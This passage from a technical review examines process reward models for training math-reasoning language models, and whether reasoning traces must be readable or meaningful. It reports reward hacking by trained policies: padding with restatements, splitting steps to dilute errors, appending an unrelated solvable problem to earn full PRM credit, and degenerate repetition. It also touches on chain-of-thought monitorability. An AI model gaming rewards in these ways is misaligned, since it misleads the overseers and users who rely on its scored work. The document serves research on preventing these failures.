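| 3 | 0.90 | −0.05 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 5 | not used | 0 | 0 |

The total for the whole solution is the first step's score, 0.98, plus the answer reward. Inserting a hundred restatements after the first step would not change this total.

Delta resembles the advantage, except that it subtracts the later score from the earlier one. A restatement has an advantage of zero, yet under Delta the algorithm credits it with its full score of 0.98, and credits a difficult but necessary step with 0.90. Delta removes only the extra credit from all the steps that follow. Like TAMER in the dog-training experiments, the learner chooses actions by their immediate rating, and it depends on the answer reward to favor steps that help reach the answer.

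| Reward for Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| Right answers only | 30.58% |
| With summed step scores | 11.16% |
| With Clip | 30.30% |
| With Delta | 30.68% |
| With Clip and Delta | 31.44% |

The corrections clearly stop the damage, but it is harder to see much benefit from the step scores that remain. Gao and colleagues used Clip and Delta together on six Qwen models. Compared with rewarding right answers alone, this changed MATH accuracy by between −0.42 and +0.86 points when they took each model's single most likely solution. When they sampled solutions at random, all six models improved, by 0.41 to 1.84 points.

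### Splitting steps to raise an average

Padding can pay even when the total reward has a fixed upper limit. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, trained PRMs on labels from a language model that checked each solution 16 times, with a majority vote on every step. They then tried several ways of using a PRM to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B. One reward was

0.4 × (share of steps judged correct) + 0.6 × (1 if the PRM accepts the whole solution, otherwise 0).

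This reward can never exceed 1, however long the solution is. The policy still learned to split simple operations into many small steps, and of the four rewards Rahman and colleagues compared, this one produced the lowest accuracy.

Their example asks for the sum of all bases b > 9 in which the number written 17 divides the number written 97. The policy solved this in 19 steps at training step 80 and in 39 steps at training step 270. Both solutions reached the correct answer, 70. The longer one opens with a step about needing to understand the notation, followed by separate steps stating that each number is in base b. Later, a list meant to include only the divisors of 56 greater than 16 also includes 14, which takes two more steps to rule out.

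Splitting a solution into more steps can raise its reward by diluting errors. One wrong step out of five leaves 80% correct, while one out of twenty leaves 95%, a difference that adds 0.06 to the reward in this formula. A flawless solution gains nothing by splitting, so the incentive is strongest on problems where the policy often makes mistakes. Nearly every added step can be valid and easy to follow, which makes this padding in the strict sense. Errors also became harder to catch when another reward led to ever longer solutions, because the PRM struggled to judge them and marked few steps wrong.

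Rahman and colleagues also observed the reverse. When one reward divided each step's credit by the number of steps, the policy put its whole solution inside a single pair of step markers and received full credit if the PRM approved that one step.

Their PRMs also made plain scoring errors. Without strict rules on format, the policy learned to answer the assigned problem incorrectly and then append an unrelated one that it could solve. In one case, it gave a wrong answer to a question about walking speeds, then multiplied a small matrix by −½. The PRM scored the appended work and gave the response the maximum score of 1.0. Accuracy on test problems fell almost to zero, while the training reward stayed at its maximum.

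The simplest successful reward was based only on the PRM's verdict on the whole solution, which the PRM gave after explaining and judging each step. The policy trained with this reward averaged 47.4% on six benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for training on true answers. Three of those benchmarks have only 30 or 40 problems, and the lead was smaller, 85.4% to 83.7%, on MATH-500, the largest for which the labels are well tested. Still, checking steps can help train a policy even when the policy isn't rewarded for each approved step.

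### When the penalty falls on length

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, measured how repetitive a model's responses can become. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an ordinary PRM and with several alternatives, all based on rollout labels. For each response, they calculated the share of two-word sequences that were repeats, did the same for three-word sequences, and took the larger figure. The score ranges from 0, for a text that never repeats a pair of words, to nearly 1, for one that repeats the same phrase endlessly.

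Under the ordinary PRM, the reward rose quickly, accuracy fell, and the repetition score came close to its maximum. One response solves most of an arithmetic sequence problem correctly, then writes 9 · 99 instead of 9 · 9. After that, it keeps repeating "Let's solve the first 9 terms" and ends in fragments such as "Let9". A reader might accept the early repetitions as padding, but would not approve the fragments.

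Their own method, Conditional Reward Modeling, trains a model to predict h, the probability that a solution first goes wrong at a given step, assuming it was sound until then. The reward for the step is

log(1 − h).

The reward log(1 − h) is zero for a perfectly safe step and negative for any other. The rewards add up to the logarithm of the product of the (1 − h) terms, which is the estimated probability that the solution never goes wrong. The sum therefore behaves like the product in the first table. Five steps with h = 0.02 give a total reward of about −0.10, and twenty give about −0.40.

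Training with this reward stayed stable without any true answers, and accuracy averaged about 49% on six benchmarks, compared with about 44% for training on true answers alone and about 37% for the ordinary PRM. Zhang, Shan and colleagues attribute the improvement to their model's training, which ties the step rewards to the outcome by pushing the product toward 1 for solutions with right answers and toward 0 for the rest.

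Their further tests support the view that the formula alone isn't enough. When they took logarithms of the ordinary PRM's scores, the policy stopped repeating itself, but its responses became much shorter, and MATH-500 accuracy was 71.4% instead of 77.8%. Every step now reduced the total reward, so the shortest response lost the least. They also tried their own model with a reward of 1 − h, which is positive for acceptable steps and so, by the arithmetic above, should encourage longer responses, but the responses became shorter too. The algorithm also subtracts a baseline calculated from other responses, and Cheng and colleagues' single-step solutions show that a baseline can change how many steps a policy writes. Adding up the step rewards predicts the incentive well in the clearest cases, but not in every training setup.

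### How developers use step scores

Results like these help explain why PRMs have had more success in choosing solutions than in training policies. Cheng and colleagues note that the developers of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained with rewards for checkable answers, listed PRMs among their unsuccessful attempts. In their survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) find that PRMs often beat ORMs at selecting solutions and guiding a search when reliable step scores are available. The advantage of PRMs in reinforcement learning is less clear. Rewards for whole solutions can work better there, and PRMs may suffer from severe reward hacking, which the survey links to noisier scores and possibly to a shortage of step labels.

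A shortage of labels could explain high scores for "Thank you" or an appended matrix problem, but it can't explain why twenty valid restatements score higher than a solution. More accurate labels would still mark those restatements as approved.

Researchers still use step rewards. Among the 2026 papers discussed earlier, *VeriGate* combines them with a reward for the final answer, and the Lean project based only part of its reward on whether the software accepted each tactic. In both cases, a separate check on the outcome limits how much reward a policy can gain from acceptable steps alone. It is uncertain how much step scores help large models when the outcome is also checked, because the policies in all four sets of training experiments above had about 7 billion parameters or fewer.

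## Can rewarding progress replace rewarding correct-looking steps?

Setlur and colleagues propose rewarding each step by how much it changes the chance of reaching the correct answer, because rewarding every approved step encourages padding. Under their scheme, a restatement gets almost no reward, while a wrong step can get some if it makes the correct answer more likely. A good step also keeps its reward when a later mistake leads to a wrong answer, whereas a final-answer reward penalizes every step of a failed solution equally.

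### Progress compared with the chance of success

A simpler reward would be the chance of success after the step, which rollout labels estimate. Setlur and colleagues show a problem with this reward using an example from beam search, where a program keeps a fixed number of partial solutions (the beam), samples several next steps for each, and keeps only the best results. In their example, the beam holds two partial solutions, and the policy proposes three steps for each.

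| Chance of success before the step | Chance after each of three steps | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.55, 0.50, 0.70 | −0.05, −0.10, +0.10 |
| 0.30 | 0.50, 0.35, 0.25 | +0.20, +0.05, −0.05 |

If the program ranks steps by their chance of success, it keeps the two steps at 0.70 and 0.55. Both continue the first partial solution, even though the step at 0.55 lowered that solution's chance of success. The program drops the step that raised the other solution's chance from 0.30 to 0.50. Adding half of each change to the chance of success gives these three steps scores of 0.75, 0.525 and 0.60, so the program keeps the first and third steps, one from each solution. The third step is still slightly less likely to succeed than the one it replaces. The argument for keeping it is that a small beam should include more than one approach.

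### The effective reward

Setlur and colleagues measure progress with a second solver, the prover, which tries to complete the solution from the points before and after each step. The step's bonus is the change in the prover's chance of success, called the prover's advantage. They add this bonus to the ordinary objective, which is the policy's chance of reaching the right answer.

Under the standard update for that objective, the credit for a step is Q(policy), the policy's chance of success after the step. For the bonus, they hold fixed the partial solutions that the current policy tends to reach, and ask only how the policy should change its next step from each of them. The bonus for a step then affects that step alone. The two parts add up to what they call the effective reward,

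Q(policy) + α · A(prover),

where α sets the weight of the bonus.

A best-of-K prover needs no second model. It makes K attempts with the policy itself and succeeds if any of them is right, so its chance of success is 1 − (1 − Q)ᴷ. The table applies this formula to the four steps from the algebra example. Before the step, the policy's chance of success was 0.40, so the best-of-4 prover's was 0.87.

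| Step | Q(policy) | Advantage, best-of-4 prover | Effective reward, α = 0.5 | Advantage, best-of-32 prover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restating the question | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Valid substitution into a dead end | 0.15 | −0.39 | −0.05 | −0.006 |
| Key substitution | 0.75 | +0.13 | 0.81 | about 0 |
| Unjustified guess that happens to be right | 0.70 | +0.12 | 0.76 | about 0 |

Under the effective reward, the guess scores only slightly below the key substitution, and the dead end scores far below every other step. A reader would reject the guess and approve the dead end.

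### Choosing the prover

If the policy serves as its own prover, its advantage is Q − V, so the effective reward becomes (1 + α)Q − αV. V is the same for every step the policy could take from a given state, so it doesn't affect which steps the update favors. The update is therefore the same as the one from final answers alone, multiplied by 1 + α.

A very strong prover doesn't help either, because it succeeds from almost anywhere. The dead end barely lowers the success rate of the best-of-32 prover in the table. Setlur and colleagues give the example of solving 4x + 3y = 25 and 7x + 6y = 49. One step proposes eliminating y, and another wrongly states that the equations imply 10x + 9y = 25. A very capable prover detects the mistake and solves the problem either way, so both steps earn 0. A less capable prover succeeds after the good step but builds on the false equation after the bad one,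 so it distinguishes the two steps. A prover that is too weak fails after both.

They also prove a lower bound on how much one small update improves the policy. Leaving out constants, it is

variance of A(prover) + average of A(prover) · A(policy),

with both terms calculated over the steps that the policy writes from a state. The variance is large when the prover distinguishes those steps. The other term is negative when the prover tends to prefer steps that hurt the policy. A prover can therefore be weaker than the policy and still help, as long as it separates the policy's steps and does not disagree with the policy too much about which are good.

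Best-of-K provers suit hard problems because they magnify small increases in the policy's low chance of success. If a step raises the policy's chance from 0.05 to 0.10, a best-of-4 prover's chance rises from about 0.19 to 0.34, a change three times as large. But a best-of-K prover always ranks steps from the same state in the same order as the policy, since its chance of success rises whenever the policy's does. Getting a different ranking requires a separate model.

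Rewarding the prover's advantage also avoids a practical problem. When Setlur and colleagues instead rewarded a strong prover's chance of success, the policy learned to begin every answer with the words "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM". Restating the question leaves such a prover's chance near 1, so the step received almost the full bonus despite achieving nothing. In theory, the two rewards give the same update if the algorithm compares every possible next step, because they differ by the same amount for each one. Real training samples only a few steps, so a large positive reward can reinforce whichever of them the policy happened to write.

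Setlur and colleagues say these policies only rephrased questions and failed to solve them. However, each of the four examples they print rephrases the question and then attempts a solution in a single block of capital letters. One correctly gives 5n + 10 as the sum of five consecutive integers starting at n, while another gives −2 for an expression that equals −12.

### Results in search and training

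Setlur and colleagues first tested the idea on an artificial task where they could calculate advantages almost exactly, to keep errors in learned reward models from affecting the results. A small network had to write ten symbols containing a hidden sequence of five, and earned a reward only if the whole sequence appeared. With the prover bonus, it reached 100% accuracy in 350 training iterations, while training on the outcome alone was ineffective. The bonus helped only when the prover's ability was within a middle range.

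For mathematics, the researchers used Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, fine-tuned on MATH. They trained further models, called process advantage verifiers, to predict the prover's advantage from the text. In beam search, the policy proposed three next steps for each partial solution, and the program ranked the results by the effective reward. The program picked the final answer using an estimate of the policy's own chance of success.

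With the same computation, this search was over 8% more accurate than best-of-N selection by an outcome reward model (ORM). It matched the ORM's accuracy with 1.5 to 5 times less computation, according to the paper's summary, although one passage in the results gives a tenfold saving for the two smaller models. For the 2B policy, the best-of-4 prover worked better than the best-of-2 or best-of-32 provers.

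They also tried the three models as provers for one another. The 9B model was the best prover for the 2B policy, and the 27B model was the best for the 9B policy. For the 27B policy, the 9B model worked better than the 27B model, because the 27B model added little new as its own prover.

Reinforcement learning gives clearer evidence that a weak prover can help. Setlur and colleagues trained 2B and 9B policies with the effective reward, and separately with a reward for final answers alone. The effective reward raised test accuracy by over 7% for both sizes (the paper's summary says over 6%) and matched outcome-only training with five to six times fewer samples. The 2B model was the best prover for both policies. Both policies surpassed their provers within a few updates, but they kept improving even though the researchers did not replace the provers.

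The trained policies also differed in how varied their attempts were. With 64 or more attempts per problem, the 2B policy trained only on final answers was less likely than the model before reinforcement learning to solve a problem at least once. The policy trained with the bonus did better than the outcome-only policy at every number of attempts tested, up to 128. This fits the paper's explanation that the bonus helps a policy explore by rewarding promising steps even in solutions that fail.

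These results come from one family of models, with solutions limited to 512 tokens in training. Many current reasoning traces are far longer, and a single line in a long trace will usually change the chance of success much less than in a short one.

### Whether the bonus changes which policy is best

Adding a reward can change which policy is best, as it did for the dog that earned more by going back and forth. Klassen (2016) describes a real case in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Researchers rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle toward a goal but did not punish it for riding away, and it rode in circles.

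The slides present a theorem that shows how to avoid such loops, from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. Choose any function Φ that gives each state a number, called its potential. When an action leads from state s to state s′, add the reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. The policies that were best before are still best, and no others become best. If γ is 1, as it usually is for written solutions, Φ must be zero in the final state. A bicycle that returns to its starting point therefore gains nothing from these rewards.

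Adding F changes the long-run value of every action from Q(s, a) to Q(s, a) − Φ(s). The subtracted number depends on the state but not on the action, so the order of the actions stays the same. Ng and colleagues also show that any other form of added reward can make a worse policy look best unless one assumes more about the task. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with these rewards makes the same updates as one without them whose initial Q estimates include the potential.

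The prover's advantage looks like such a reward, with the prover's chance of success as the potential. Setlur and colleagues cite the theorem as a starting point for their design. But the theorem concerns learners that add up all future rewards, while the update in their design credits each step with only its own bonus.

The difference is large. Let R be the final result, 1 or 0, and let V(prover) be the prover's chance of success before a given step. If the algorithm added up the bonuses from that step to the end, the intermediate values would cancel and leave R − V(prover). With the final-answer reward included, the step's total credit would be

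R + α(R − V(prover)) = (1 + α)R − αV(prover).

The subtracted part is the same for every possible next step, so the expected update would again be 1 + α times the update from final answers alone. This would hold for any prover. The bonuses could reduce the noise in training but could not change which steps the policy learns to take.

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that rewarding a learner with any policy's advantages leads to the same best policy as the original reward, because the total advantage and the total reward differ only by a constant. They also prove that using Q in place of the advantage can lead to a worse policy.

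Because Setlur and colleagues do not add up the later bonuses, the prover changes what the policy learns, and the theorem does not rule out their method favoring worse steps. They trained the 9B policy with α = 3. At that weight, if the prover's advantage is 0.10 higher for one step than for another, the update favors that step even when taking it lowers the policy's own chance of success by 0.29.

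In the four-step example, the update also has a subtler effect, making restating the question more likely. With the best-of-4 prover and α = 3, restating has an effective reward of 0.40, while the average for the policy's steps is 0.22 because the dead end lowers it so much. With the full sum of bonuses, restating would become neither more nor less likely. The effect disappears once the policy has learned to avoid the dead end. It is a risk in principle, but in the experiments most values of α between 0.5 and 6 still improved on outcome-only training.

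According to *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026), a step reward is safe to maximize if every action followed by the highest total reward also gives the best outcome. The learner will choose a worse action if that action alone has the highest total, and may choose it if it ties with a good one. A reward for approval often produces such ties, for example between a restatement and a key substitution.

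### Limits of progress as a reward

Since progress depends on the solver, developers have to choose a prover, and the right choice changes as the policy improves. Setlur and colleagues left open how to find good provers for a changing policy. They suggested training the prover and the policy together but did not try it.

Measuring progress also takes a lot of computation. For each policy, one study collected over 300,000 partial solutions and estimated each one's chance of success from 20 rollouts. Progress is the difference between two such estimates, so it contains the noise from both. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (Lee, Hong and Lee, 2026) compared several ways of labeling the same solutions. Labels based on the effective reward took 2.38 times as many generated tokens as ordinary rollout labels.

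Lee and colleagues' own method avoids most rollouts by reading probabilities from a language model. It measures how much a step raises the log-probability of the correct answer, then subtracts the average change for several wrong answers. If a step doubles the probability of the correct answer and halves that of each wrong one, it scores log 2 − (−log 2), or about 1.39. A redundant step barely changes these probabilities, so it scores near zero. The method used 98% fewer tokens than rollout labeling. A process reward model (PRM) trained on its labels scored 58.8 on PRMBench, compared with 49.6 for one trained on labels based on the effective reward and 38.8 for one trained on ordinary rollout labels.

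All three kinds of label need a known correct answer, because nobody can count successful rollouts without a way to recognize success. A person can judge a step without a known answer, as in a legal argument or an open research problem.

Even when the answer is known, measuring progress toward it doesn't show whether a step was justified, so a lucky guess gets nearly as much reward as the key substitution. Training on many problems would discourage guessing where guesses usually fail but encourage it where they usually succeed, leaving readers with steps that nobody can check.

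Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, trained a reward model on outcome labels alone so that its score at every word predicts its final score. In one test, the model's score dropped sharply when a list of Fibonacci numbers gave 10 instead of 8. An 8-billion-parameter version trained on mathematics averaged 44.9 on ProcessBench, slightly better than other methods that used only outcomes. The Alibaba team's 7-billion-parameter PRM, trained on filtered step labels, scored 73.5. The two started from different base models, but the gap fits earlier evidence that step labels matter for finding errors.

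### Scoring correctness and success together

Some researchers therefore keep both signals. Chen, He and colleagues (2025), in *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals*, took the idea from A*, a classic algorithm for finding short routes. A* ranks a partial route by its cost so far plus an estimate of the cost still to come. Their model, BiRM, has one output that predicts whether the steps so far are correct and another that predicts the chance of reaching the right answer. The score of a partial solution is

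correctness so far + β · chance of success,

where β sets the balance.

In the four-step example, suppose the correctness output gives 1 to the three valid steps and 0 to the guess, and β is 1. The key substitution then scores 1.75, the restatement 1.40, the dead end 1.15 and the guess 0.70. Correctness alone would score the first three equally, and the chance of success alone would place the guess second. The restatement still scores well because BiRM uses the chance of success after a step, not how much the step changed it. This does little harm when a program compares steps from the same state, but adding up these scores in training would reward padding. Chen and colleagues designed BiRM for choosing and searching among solutions.

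The model was trained on 225,000 solutions. The correctness labels came from the language model DeepSeek-V3, so they are predictions of human approval rather than records of it. The table shows best-of-N accuracy, averaged over three sets of problems and three values of N from 128 to 512.

| Model that wrote the solutions | Majority voting | ORM | PRM trained on correctness | BiRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
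| Qwen2.5-3B | 58.1% | 58.9% | 59.9% | 61.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.6% | 64.7% | 66.3% | 68.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.4% | 50.3% | 51.5% | 54.1% |

In beam search on MATH-500, BiRM beat the PRM by 3.8 points and the ORM by 5.0. On PRMBench, the correctness model was better at detecting errors early in a solution and the model of success was better at detecting late ones, but BiRM beat both throughout. A prediction of success is probably least reliable near the start, when most of the solution is still unwritten.

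*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (Gan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses human labels for the correctness part. It trains a PRM on a fifth of PRM800K together with solutions labeled only by outcome. For each step, the model predicts the probability of breaking a sound solution and the probability of repairing a broken one. These probabilities update a score, which is the probability that the solution is sound so far. If a solution is certainly sound and the next step has a 0.8 chance of breaking it, the score falls from 1 to 0.2. If the following step has a 0.9 chance of repairing a broken solution and a 0.05 chance of breaking a sound one, the score rises to 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.91.

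Human labels train the scores in the middle of a solution, and outcome labels train the score at the end. Because each score depends on the one before, the outcome labels also affect the scores for earlier steps. Gan and colleagues removed each source of labels in turn.

| Labels used to train the PRM | Best-of-N | Beam search | ProcessBench | Accuracy of a policy trained with the PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
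| Human step labels only | 72.0 | 59.7 | 58.3 | 59.8 |
| Outcome labels only | 74.2 | 69.5 | 56.2 | 61.6 |
| Both | 74.4 | 72.2 | 65.8 | 65.4 |

Outcome labels alone were nearly as good as outcome and human labels together for choosing among finished solutions. Adding human labels improved beam search by 2.7 points and error finding by 9.6. Human labels alone did worst in beam search, where the program has to predict which partial solutions will succeed.

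The results in the last column call for more caution. Training on final answers without any PRM reached 63.0, and adding the combined PRM raised this to 65.4. The whole gain comes from AIME, a small set of competition problems, where accuracy rose from 23.3% to 38.9%, while the average on the other five benchmarks fell slightly, from 70.9% to 70.7%. Using a standard PRM trained on human labels instead left the policy at 59.0, just below its accuracy before training. Yet the algorithm used step scores only on problems where every sampled solution had failed, and rewarded right answers on all the others.

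Other 2026 methods use the outcome to limit the effect of step scores. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a PRM can reward fluent but wrong solutions. Its method centers the scores of wrong solutions around zero. If three wrong solutions to a problem score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, they receive +0.1, 0 and −0.1. Their average reward is zero, but the policy can still learn which of them were better.

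*Reconciling Process Supervision with Outcome-Based Credit in Agentic Policy Optimization* (2026) applies a stricter rule to agents, which act over several turns. Every turn starts with the same credit, based on the final result. The step signal then multiplies each turn's credit by a positive weight, and the weights average 1. If a successful run has a credit of +1 per turn, three turns might receive +1.4, +1.0 and +0.6. In a failed run, every turn's credit stays negative, however sensible the turn looked. This prevents agents from being rewarded for approved actions that lead to failure, but it also rules out positive credit for good steps in failed attempts, which Setlur and colleagues wanted step rewards to provide. Padding in a successful run still earns positive credit.

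## Does reasoning have to make sense to a reader in order to help the model?

People solving a hard problem usually test small cases, guess, follow an idea until it fails, and go back to fix mistakes before they reach a clean argument. Reasoning models, which write long traces before they answer, do much the same. A labeler who wants every step to be valid would reject many of these steps, including some that help.

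Suppose a policy has a 0.40 chance of solving a problem and makes an arithmetic slip that lowers that chance to 0.20. Two steps later it corrects the slip, which raises the chance to 0.45. The correction has an advantage of +0.25, more than most steps in a flawless solution. Yet because it comes after a mistake, Uesato and colleagues' rule would mark it incorrect, and in most of PRM800K it would have no label.

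### Labeling traces that correct themselves

Yang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the First Error*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write long traces. Its solutions averaged 5.7 expressions such as "rethink" or "reconsider" on MATH problems and 12 on the 30 harder problems of the AIME 2024 competition.

One test of how existing process reward models (PRMs) handle repairs used solutions with correct final answers, sorted into two groups. In the first group every step was correct, and in the second each solution made a mistake and later fixed it. The Alibaba team's PRM accepted 98% of the first group and 88% of the second. A PRM from the company Skywork accepted 93% and 59%, and Wang and colleagues' Math-Shepherd model accepted 79% and 27%.

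Yang and colleagues replaced the usual rule with two others. They count a step as incorrect if it builds on an earlier mistake, even if its own algebra is right, and as correct if it fixes the mistake or starts a new approach without errors.

One trace they print shows why the steps after a mistake can be worth labeling. The task is to find the area of a triangle ABC inscribed in a circle, with C on the 120° arc cut off by the chord AB. The model states that the angle at C is 60°, writes "Wait, no", reconsiders, and settles on 60° again, but the angle is 120°. The model then correctly calculates the circle's radius, which doesn't depend on that angle. With the lengths given in this problem, even the area is the same for both angles, 3√2/4.

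OpenAI's o1 labeled the training data under the new rules. When people checked a sample of labels and the reasons for them, they accepted 96.3% of o1's labels and 66.8% of GPT-4o's, though reading o1's reasons may have made them more likely to agree. The process reward model (PRM) trained on o1's labels did better than the others at choosing among 64 solutions to each MATH-500 problem, choosing each next step from eight candidates, and classifying individual steps.

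| PRM | Best of 64 | Choosing each step | Step labels (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 81.6% | 75.0% | 82.8 |
| Alibaba team | 77.6% | 73.8% | 76.8 |
| Wang and colleagues | 77.8% | 70.2% | 52.3 |
| Trained on PRM800K | 71.2% | 68.2% | 75.8 |

The PRM trained on PRM800K approved 96% of the correct steps, but only 64% of the steps it approved were correct.

Labels after the first error explain only a small part of this lead. Yang and colleagues trained another PRM on the same solutions, cut off at the first mistake. With 64 candidates, it chose the right answer on 78.0% of MATH-500 problems, compared with 79.2% for the PRM trained on whole solutions. When they added more solutions until both PRMs had the same number of labeled steps, the PRM trained on truncated solutions also reached 79.2%. On AIME 2024, the PRM trained on whole solutions stayed ahead, but by only two problems.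 Later steps therefore seem useful mainly because they yield more labels per solution. The rest of the lead probably comes from o1's labels and from training on long traces like the ones in the test.

Rollouts have the same problem, because completers also correct mistakes. Yang and colleagues found that two completers produced the same hard label for only 79% of steps, and agreement fell as solutions got longer.

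### Traces from the wrong maze

Following repairs more carefully still assumes that a trace helps because of its content. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Beyond Semantics* by giving models traces unrelated to the problem.

They had to find a path through a 30 × 30 maze. The traces came from A*, the route-finding algorithm that inspired BiRM. Each line of a trace records a cell, its distance from the start, an estimate of its distance to the goal, and whether the algorithm has just discovered the cell or finished with it. A program can check every line, which nobody can do reliably for reasoning in ordinary language.

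The researchers trained small models of about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes. They trained one group on only the mazes and their correct paths, and a second group on the A* trace for each maze as well. For a third group, they "swapped" the traces, so each maze was followed by a different maze's trace and then the correct path for the original maze. The table gives results on new mazes of the kind used in training. "Wilson" mazes have no loops, while "Searchformer" mazes have scattered walls and can contain loops.

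| Training data | Correct paths | Correct paths that had a valid trace |
|---|---|---|
| Wilson, paths only | 10.0% | no trace |
| Wilson, own traces | 79.9% | 97.7% |
| Wilson, swapped traces | 83.3% | 0% |
| Searchformer, own traces | 56.2% | 81.1% |
| Searchformer, swapped traces | 89.1% | 0% |

A swapped trace contains no information about the maze the model is solving, so the model can't get the path from it. Yet models that wrote such traces found far more paths than the model that wrote none. On cave-like mazes unlike those in training, the Searchformer model with swapped traces solved 95.4%, compared with 62.1% for the one with proper traces. On one other type of maze, though, the Wilson model with proper traces did slightly better than the one with swapped traces, 54.0% to 52.6%.

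Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct paths didn't make the traces valid more often either. The Searchformer model with proper traces rose in accuracy from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct paths that had a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. In the Wilson model, that share stayed near 98%. Both models with swapped traces also improved, to 98.5% and 99.5%, without writing a valid trace.

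The experiment doesn't show why irrelevant traces help. Accuracy fell when the researchers swapped some of the traces, then recovered as the swapped share approached 100%. They think this suggests that a consistent pattern matters more than a correct one. They also speculate that a trace works like extra text added to the prompt, which can make a good answer more likely even if the text means nothing to a reader. *Position* (2025), a paper from the same group, argues for these reasons against treating such text as a record of thinking.

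It is doubtful how far this carries over to mathematics. These models were trained on only one kind of puzzle and no human language, and they evidently could find paths without using the content of the trace. In a long calculation, later lines use numbers from earlier ones, so an error usually carries through to the answer. Valmeekam and colleagues report largely consistent results after fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter language model, but they also used mazes. Their validity test is also strict, since one bad line makes a whole trace invalid. Still, the maze results show that a model can depend on writing a trace even if it doesn't use the trace's meaning.

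### Right and wrong facts

In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) ran a similar comparison on questions in English. One question lists a man's jobs with their dates and asks where else he worked while he was at Haigazian University in 1965 and 1966. A correct trace names the type of question and quotes the relevant fact, that he worked for the History Museum of Armenia from 1964 to 1975. An incorrect trace names the wrong type and quotes some other job, but both traces end with the right answer.

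The researchers fine-tuned models on answers alone, correct traces, or incorrect traces. They used three datasets: CoTemp QA, which has questions like the one above; MARCO, which has real search queries; and bAbI, which has short artificial stories.

| Model and dataset | Answers only | Correct traces | Incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, CoTemp QA | 60.3% | 52.9% | 63.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, CoTemp QA | 44.7% | 39.6% | 45.6% |
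| Llama-3.1-8B, CoTemp QA | 82.9% | 82.0% | 79.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, MARCO | 3.4% | 26.3% | 20.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, MARCO | 33.4% | 33.7% | 28.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, bAbI | 97.9% | 94.4% | 95.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, bAbI | 96.5% | 94.4% | 86.2% |

Correct traces beat incorrect ones in four of the seven comparisons and lost in three. The table supports Bhambri and colleagues' conclusion that correct traces don't reliably improve answers, but it is weaker evidence that the content of traces is irrelevant. In five of the seven rows, the model trained on answers alone beat the one trained on correct traces, so these questions seldom required a written trace. Traces helped most for Qwen3-1.7B on MARCO, where correct traces did six points better than incorrect ones.

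The two kinds of trace also differed less when the trained models answered questions than they did in the training data. By the paper's scoring, the two smaller models trained on irrelevant facts still quoted the relevant fact for 57% and 74% of CoTemp questions.

### Traces that people find easy to follow

Readers can find a correct trace hard to follow and a wrong one easy. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) compared readability with accuracy directly in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* They fine-tuned four models on CoTemp QA with four kinds of trace: the long traces of DeepSeek-R1, summaries of those traces in under 100 words, explanations written afterwards, and the short correct traces described above. They recruited 100 people online and had each group of 25 rate five examples of one kind of trace from 1 to 5.

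The R1 traces gave the highest accuracy in three of the four models. Readers also gave them the lowest ratings, with medians between 3.31 and 3.48 on questions such as whether they could follow each step without confusion. The short correct traces scored between 4.56 and 4.86 and helped accuracy least. Readers rated the mental effort of following an R1 trace at 4.65, compared with 2.31 for a short correct one.

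So the traces people preferred did not train the best models. But an R1 trace, besides differing in readability, is much longer than a summary and may include considerations that the summary leaves out. Either difference could help a model learn. Raters also didn't find the traces to be gibberish, since 3.4 is above the middle of the scale. A fairer test would hold length and content fixed and change only how clearly the trace is written.

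### Does outcome training make reasoning unreadable?

R1's reasoning developed largely under rewards for right answers, which don't encourage a model to write for a reader, so it could become confusing without anyone training it to be. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school math and rewarded only correct answers. Its solutions grew longer as it began solving each problem in several ways, and later became largely unintelligible, though they still ended in the right answer. Contractors with 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at judging whether the solutions were correct, especially on problems the model often got wrong.

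Later reasoning models mostly write reasoning that a reader can follow. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested five of them on difficult questions that the models had answered correctly. A language model rated the legibility of each reasoning trace from 0 for gibberish to 4 for text that is easy to follow. Average scores ranged from 97.3% of the maximum for Qwen3 235B to 99.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 99.2%, and no trace from any model scored below 50%.

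These scores are compatible with the low human ratings of R1 because the two measure different things. The rubric allows confused reasoning and wrong turns as long as a reader can follow them, while the participants rated how easy and predictable the reasoning was. The contractors in Kirchner and colleagues' study had an even harder task because they had to find errors under time pressure, and a trace can be too long for anyone to check even when each sentence is readable.

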